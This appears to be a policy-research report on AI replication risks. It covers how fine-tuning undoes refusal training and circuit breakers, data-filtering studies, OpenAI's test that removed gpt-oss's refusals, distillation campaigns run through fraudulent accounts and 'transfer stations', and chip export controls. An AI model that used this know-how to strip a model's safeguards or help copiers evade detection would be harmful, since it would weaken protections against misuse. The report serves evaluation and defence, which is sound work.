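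The underlying problem is that a good explanation helps copiers as well as customers. A mathematician who wants a proof and a copier who wants training data send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the answer less useful to both. Refusing a whole subject is more practical when few customers need it. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's block on cybersecurity questions in Claude Fable 5 stopped one attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Such blocks also prevent legitimate security staff from getting help, as Hugging Face found.

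### Why trained refusals don't last

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that distilled models often lose the safety training of their teacher models. But in 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text as they learned to imitate ChatGPT. The training data may explain the difference, since everyday conversations with ChatGPT include refusals that a student model can learn from, while solutions to math problems don't.

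After a developer releases a model's weights, any protection has to be in the model itself, usually as training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add this training late, using a tiny amount of data compared with what the model has already learned from. It changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of the knowledge in place, and a small amount of further training can undo the change. The 2023 copies also show that a little fine-tuning changes how a model behaves much more than what it knows.

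CFG's *Beyond the binary* notes that users sometimes accidentally weaken the safeguards while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. But safeguards that developers add after the main training have generally failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often much sooner. A step is one update to the weights, and several hundred can take less than an hour on a small model.

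### Removing the knowledge

If adding knowledge to a model is harder than changing its behavior, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data.

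The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list, which takes very little compute, and flagged the documents that contained enough of them, about 8 percent of the total. A small language model then read the flagged documents and selected which to remove. The whole process used less than 1 percent as much compute as training the main model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Much of that material was presumably harmless.

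The researchers tested what the models had learned with biology questions that could be relevant to weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on four-choice questions. They dropped the questions that models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the models never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

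O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking.

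The 10,000-step attacks were small. Each took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 to rent at $3 per chip-hour, and used less than a thousandth as much text as the models' original training. The experiment therefore sets a minimum for the attacker's costs, but does not show what $10,000 or $1 million would achieve. The rental price also excludes the work of finding suitable text and the knowledge needed to use it.

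Filtering also does little if the user supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might provide. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information.

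This weakness matters less if a search engine can find the information, because people could then find it without the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. They also see a use for the weakness in closed models, where a provider could leave dangerous biology out of the model and give trusted scientists access to a separate database.

The weakness is more serious for faked intimate images. An image generator's training data probably includes no photographs of most private individuals, so there is nothing about them to filter out, and the person who wants the fake supplies the photographs.

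The results may not apply to much larger models, which might infer the missing facts from the ordinary biology they learned. They may not apply to other subjects either. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialized facts that appear in a limited number of documents, whereas hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer can hardly remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers.

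O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on false information about biological threats, hoping its errors would be even harder to correct than the gaps left by filtering. This worked no better than filtering, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models better at guessing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

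Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out how dangerous it could then become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They reduced gpt-oss-120b's refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability, then trained it further in biology and hacking using OpenAI's own methods.

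In biology the model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, on all but one of the company's tests, where it led by one point. It was generally the best open-weight model tested, but usually by a small margin. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

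The extra training made little difference in hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to have a 75 percent chance of solving a professional-level challenge. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

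OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had an interest in being able to release the model, but its tests also assumed an attacker with better tools than most real attackers have.

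Several of the study's weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The team had a limited supply of training problems, used fairly simple software tools, and didn't try giving the model the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But the team also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably understated what they could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The study also includes a small test of filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut this way. After both models were trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly everything on their topic. If a fact appears in a thousand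 documents, a model can still learn it from five hundred. A developer that wants to keep a model from learning a subject probably has to filter out almost all the material on it.

The finding about hacking no longer holds for open-weight models in general, as GLM-5.3's attacks showed. Moonshot provided a more recent test of protecting weights when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Outsiders can't tell how much difference this made, because they don't know how well the model would have hacked without the change.

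Even a perfect data filter would protect only the models trained with it. An attacker who finds that one open-weight model lacks knowledge of pathogens can download another of similar quality, which costs less than retraining the first. Filtering would therefore slow attackers much more if every developer of leading open-weight models used it. There are only a handful of these developers, but most are now in China, and if even one declined to filter, anyone could use its models instead.

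## Reported copying campaigns and limits on access

Experiments can show that distillation works, but not which companies use it on a competitor's model or how much they gain. Most public information on this comes from American AI companies that accuse Chinese ones of copying them, and from the US government, which supports the accusers.

### The companies' accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, which Reuters saw and The Standard reported.

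| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Skills it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no separate figure | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | using tools, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no separate figure | coding, using tools |
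| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP, a Washington think tank, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that these are Anthropic's own counts, that they cover different periods, and that no outsider has verified them.

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, help from other firms that had noticed the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That alone is weak evidence, since many honest customers also switch to a new model at once. The technical data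 would be much better evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusations, because it sells the product that cheaper copies would compete with and has used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported.

OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the answers automatically. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggests that OpenAI had tried to block this activity but had not stopped it.

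Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognized the attack in real time. Mahmood told Congress that Google, like Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese companies. But TechBriefly (2026) reports that Google mostly blamed private firms and researchers, that the attempts seemed to come from all over the world, and that Google gave no details about suspects.

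### The joint advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further, issuing a joint cybersecurity advisory that accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The table combines their list with a summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

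| Company and its models | American models it allegedly copied |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 to GPT-5, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Fable 5, GPT-3 to GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5, Grok Code Fast |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus and Claude Code; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
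| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Zhipu AI, or Z.AI (GLM) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus |

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it.

They recommend that American AI companies detect and block suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share evidence with one another, with cloud providers and with services that offer many companies' models through one interface.

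### Dates that do not fit

The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek copied the models listed for it to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, in February 2025. Only the older GPT-4 models on the list were available in time.

The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek kept the names. It updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the final V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the spring updates. GPT-5 came out in August, two weeks before V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as the experimental V3.2, so it could only have contributed to the final version. This reading would explain the names but not the period, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both came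 out after mid-2025.

The list also omits OpenAI's o1, even though OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning when R1 came out, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a false account.

The claim about Kimi K3 has a different timing problem. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3. The agencies later wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for it. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on June 24 that Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 for everyone after the Commerce Department put it under export controls two weeks earlier. Moonshot released K3 on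 July 16. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped train the open model Olmo 3, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3. Moonshot could still have used some Fable answers in a late round of fine-tuning, which takes little time, but that would be much less than copying Fable.

The agencies may well have better evidence than they published, but mistakes in the parts outsiders can check make the rest harder to trust.

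Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered another kind of evidence in July, when he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). He may have meant telltale habits, such as some Chinese models calling themselves Claude. Lambert thinks they learned this from Claude's reasoning in their training data. But people often post chatbots' answers online, so a model can also pick up such phrases from ordinary web text.

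### Evidence from Chinese documents

Some evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than from the accusers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

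By its own account, at least one of the six companies has trained models on the outputs of American models. But its researchers disclosed this openly, and their papers are not evidence of fake accounts or of tens of millions of exchanges.

### How much the copiers gained

The number of requests is a poor measure of what a copier gained. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. But he expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

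Thirteen million exchanges may be negligible for training a whole model, but not necessarily for teaching it one skill. Muennighoff and colleagues queried Gemini on fewer than 60,000 questions and used its answers to nearly double another model's score on a math competition. Many of the 13 million exchanges may also have been of little use for copying. A coding assistant can make dozens of requests for a single task, and according to the agencies, MiniMax also used Claude Code for its everyday programming.

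The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it excludes the data obtained through distillation. But the price of the answers alone can hardly have made that figure misleading. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic counted would cost less than $190,000, or about 3 percent of the $5.6 million, at 25,000 tokens each and $50 per million tokens, the price Fortune (2026) gives for Fable's output. Anthropic's count covers only one supplier, however, and the research a copier avoids is worth more than the price of the answers.

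Researchers who doubt the "core" claim mostly point to the training that follows distillation. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful for getting a model started in a new subject. The developer then has to do long reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the model's final performance. Lambert also says that the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, makes a similar argument and compares distillation with the American practice of paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but copying a model is cheaper and easier. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so this writer isn't neutral either.

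Reuters' sources also disagree. A US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. Outsiders can't settle the question without the companies' training records.

### The replies

The accused companies have said almost nothing. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from the first three in February, and none of the six answered The Next Web's questions in September.

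In July, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, dismissed the accusations about Kimi K3 as lacking any evidence and pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That interval is weak evidence against copying, since copying is one way to achieve it. After the advisory, the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, described those companies' regional limits as unfair terms, and threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026) attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

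The charge of double standards is partly fair. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. But Moonshot had released the weights of K2.5, so Thinking Machines didn't need to deceive anyone. The American complaint is mainly about false identities and broken terms of service. The ministry disputes the fairness of those terms and rejects the allegations, but doesn't specifically address the false accounts.

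Chinese officials were more flexible in private. AsiaOne reports that at a July meeting in Chengdu, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### Controlling who gets answers

An originator that sells access to a model has four main ways to keep copiers out.

Identity checks require customers to show who they are before they get an account, or before they get a large one. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most.

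Regional limits exclude whole countries. Anthropic offers no commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

Usage monitoring relies on patterns across requests, because a copier's individual requests can look harmless. A request for a careful data analysis is ordinary unless hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

Several firms can piece together such a pattern by sharing signals. Suppose a copier wants a million answers and spreads the work over 1,000 accounts at four providers. Each account makes only 1,000 requests, no more than a busy programmer might make. Each provider sees only a quarter of the accounts, so the campaign becomes obvious only when the providers compare what they have seen.

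Resellers weaken all four because they buy access and sell it on, so the originator sees the reseller's accounts and location instead of the real customer's. Chinese developers use a gray market of these services, called "transfer stations". Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. SCSP cautions that not every customer of a transfer station is a copier, and many may simply want to use a model that isn't sold in their country.

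Some defenses limit what a copier can extract after gaining access. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

The agencies' advice to alter answers secretly is riskier. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 25,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest ones, and those honest customers will get worse answers without knowing it. The Next Web makes the same objection. If a provider closes an account by mistake, the customer can at least complain.

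### Laws and threats of sanctions

OpenAI and Anthropic's contract terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under a false name. Distillation itself is legal. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation.

The US government has mostly issued warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying campaigns. According to ASIS International, his planned measures included telling American companies about attempts to copy their models and helping them coordinate. Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) describes the bills in Congress, executive order and committee oversight that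 the alarm prompted. Lambert objects that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps a standard technique together with fraud.

On July 22, in a post that PC Watch reproduced, Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organizations that American exporters need a license to supply. According to Zhou, by mid-October the US government had not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy against it. The main new restriction in November was a rule on chips in overseas data centers.

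Fedasiuk thinks the government already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against large-scale fraud, not against distillation. He argues that a general ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. His distinction is sensible, but to act on it the government would need proof of who was behind the false accounts and would have to show that proof to someone.

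### What access limits achieve

Raising the price of answers would do little to deter a large copier. Even at Fable's price of $50 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens estimated by Interconnects would cost $7.5 million to $20 million. Moonshot alone raised $2 billion in May, so it could pay double that without much difficulty. Access limits are more useful if they delay copiers by interrupting the supply of answers or lowering their quality.

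*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, is the one report of such a delay. It cites an unnamed source who says that safeguards against distillation helped delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next flagship model. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, about a month late. The new chip rule then threatened to push it into 2027. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one anonymous source who blames the safeguards for only part of the month's delay, but it fits the view that safeguards slow Chinese developers without stopping them. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 in November, though it built that model on an existing one, which may already contain whatever Zhipu had learned from American models.

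Only a handful of American developers, the large cloud providers and the bigger resellers have to cooperate to limit access. But a copier needs only one good model to learn from, so the developer with the weakest checks limits how well the others' checks work. Copiers can also learn from open-weight models, which access limits don't cover.

A company that can pay resellers can easily get around the limits, but an amateur will find it much harder. Identity checks also burden honest customers, especially students, small startups and independent security researchers, who have the least paperwork to show. Regional limits shut out everyone in China, including people with harmless uses such as homework help.

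Interconnected predicts that an end to distillation would temporarily set back Chinese AI, and that independent companies such as Moonshot would suffer most because they lack the data that large technology firms collect from their own products. A developer that can no longer distill from another model can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successful attempts for training, but this takes more computing power. Access limits therefore delay a copier longest when it is also short of chips.

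## The effect of chip controls on followers

Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls to try to keep Chinese AI developers short of chips. Most leading open-weight models now come from China, so the controls are also the main government attempt to slow replicators. They are imprecise, because a chip shortage slows all AI work, not only the dangerous kinds.

### Why chips are a tempting target

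Unlike a stolen file, which a thousand people can use at once, a smuggled chip is useful only to whoever has it. Chips are also expensive, and compute was by far the largest cost of reproducing GPT-3. Few companies can make the best chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need a building with a lot of power and cooling. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a data center in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite images and the center's cooling equipment.

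Even Stout (2026), a critic of the controls, accepts part of this reasoning, writing in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that export controls are most likely to work on physical technology that a government can identify and isolate.

### From shipments to rentals

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the controls. The law firm King & Spalding lists rules from October 2022, October 2023, and October and December 2024 that restricted exports of advanced chips and some of the machines that make them. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply Chinese companies' operations in other countries, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

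Policy then loosened for a while. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In December the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips.

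Throughout this period, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company from a third country could therefore install Nvidia servers in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba.

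A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). It requires a license to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not ban rentals directly, but data centers that already provide such computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

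The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who the data center's customers are, though it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters. It also deletes an AI Diffusion Rule category that would have put some model weights under export control.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, these would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek's R1, and more than four years to perform the number it guesses for OpenAI's o1. A developer under the limit can still build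 a respectable model, but not one near the frontier.

The limit applies to each data center, or to several that work as one. A developer could perhaps rent a little less than the limit at many unconnected sites. This would be of little use for a large training run, in which the chips constantly exchange results, but it would work well enough for small experiments or serving customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

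### The gap in computing power

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI puts that at about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world.

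Huawei cannot easily catch up with Nvidia because it has too little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much of this memory, but it should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

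These comparisons don't show how much of the gap the controls caused. The Horinger figure compares single sites, and a country can have many. MiniMax and Zhipu have less money than Anthropic, and might have spent far less on compute even if they could have bought any chip. The memory shortage is better evidence, because US controls cover both the memory and the equipment for making it.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI, which quotes him, guesses that the overall gap in compute has not changed much so far, though the gap in the size of training runs has grown. It thinks the American data center boom could widen the gap, and that export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding Chinese chip production will probably keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years.

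### Chips that arrive anyway

In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) writes that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

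In another case, a company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Grunewald also reports, citing Chinese financing documents, that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, whose supplier is owned by an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

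Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, almost nine times the power that Horinger's computers use. The estimate comes from a private database. They also cite public trade records, in which China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so legal servers that travel through Malaysia also add to the difference. Prices are stronger evidence, because trade statistics for Indonesia and Malaysia imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far too much for ordinary ones.

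By comparison, few chips have entered legally. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since the government allowed the sales. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, considered much larger exports and warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

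### Doing more with fewer chips

A chip shortage also gives developers a reason to find methods that use less compute. DeepSeek invented GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. Older methods usually involved training a second large model to judge the attempts, and GRPO saves much of the compute this required. According to The Business Times, Zhipu says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. Leading companies can also adopt such methods.

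Chinese chips are also taking over some of the work of running models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs fewer chips working together, but each Nvidia chip no longer needed to serve customers can be used for training.

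Training on Chinese chips is harder than training on Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese chips' software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. But some developers can apparently manage without Western chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

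### What would have happened otherwise

After four years of chip controls, the best open-weight models are still only about four to ten months behind the frontier, depending on the test. We can't tell from this lag alone whether the controls worked. Compute may matter less than the US government believed, and the controls may have made little difference. Or Chinese developers may be so capable that they would have caught up by now if they had been able to buy the same chips.

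No one can observe how China's AI would have developed without chip controls, and China did not experience the controls at full strength. If almost half of its compute came through smuggling and remote use, the record mostly shows the effects of leaky controls. Companies also keep using chips they bought before a rule took effect, so a shortage may take years to affect their models.

Even the amount of compute China has is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, like Epoch AI, converts different chips into H100 equivalents by dividing their top speeds by the H100's, which overlooks differences in memory and software. It also argues that the US government needs a system for identifying cloud customers, to enforce its policies and learn how companies circumvent them.

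The November rule offers a better test, because it affects some developers more than others. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is the most direct evidence of an effect on a particular replicator, but it is a company forecast, relayed by anonymous sources, about a complete cutoff that may not happen. Moonshot also has reason to exaggerate the delay if it hopes for an exemption, or to play it down if it needs investors.

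If developers that rented chips abroad now slow down while those with chips at home do not, the rule will be the likely cause. Its effect will be harder to measure, though, because American AI companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes developers facing both problems at once.

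### Whether controls build a competitor

Stout calls the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" and argues that they push Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. He cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of the "China Rule," a US export control from 2007. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Stout worries more that companies around the world will eventually adopt Chinese chips and the software written for them. The United States would then lose sales and control over the chips that replicators use.

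The controls quite likely speed up Chinese chip development. But Hugging Face, in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, notes that China had been working on its own chips for years before the current AI boom, so selling it Nvidia chips would probably not have ended the effort. More patents also do not necessarily mean more working chips. CFR argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

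Stout also thinks China can make up for weaker chips with its abundant electricity. That would work if Huawei could make enough chips, but according to Epoch AI it can't get enough memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Stout accepts that export controls can delay China, and Epoch AI finds the long run hard to predict. The controls may be worthwhile if dangerous capabilities arrive within the next few years, even if they strengthen China's chip industry in the 2030s. If the capabilities arrive later, the delay may already have ended.

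### China's own draft controls

China may soon restrict the spread of its own AI technology. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

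The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. It is therefore most lenient about released weights, which nobody can recall, and stricter when a company installs its own model in a foreign data center, where the company could later shut it down. These rules make sense if the main aim is to protect valuable technology while Chinese open models keep spreading, but they make much less sense as a measure against misuse.

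Still, even a simplified license might let the ministry stop a particular release. Because most of the leading open-weight developers are under its jurisdiction, the Chinese government could slow the spread of a dangerous capability at the release stage more easily than the US government could, but nothing in the draft suggests that it intends to.

### Delay, compliance, avoidance and cost

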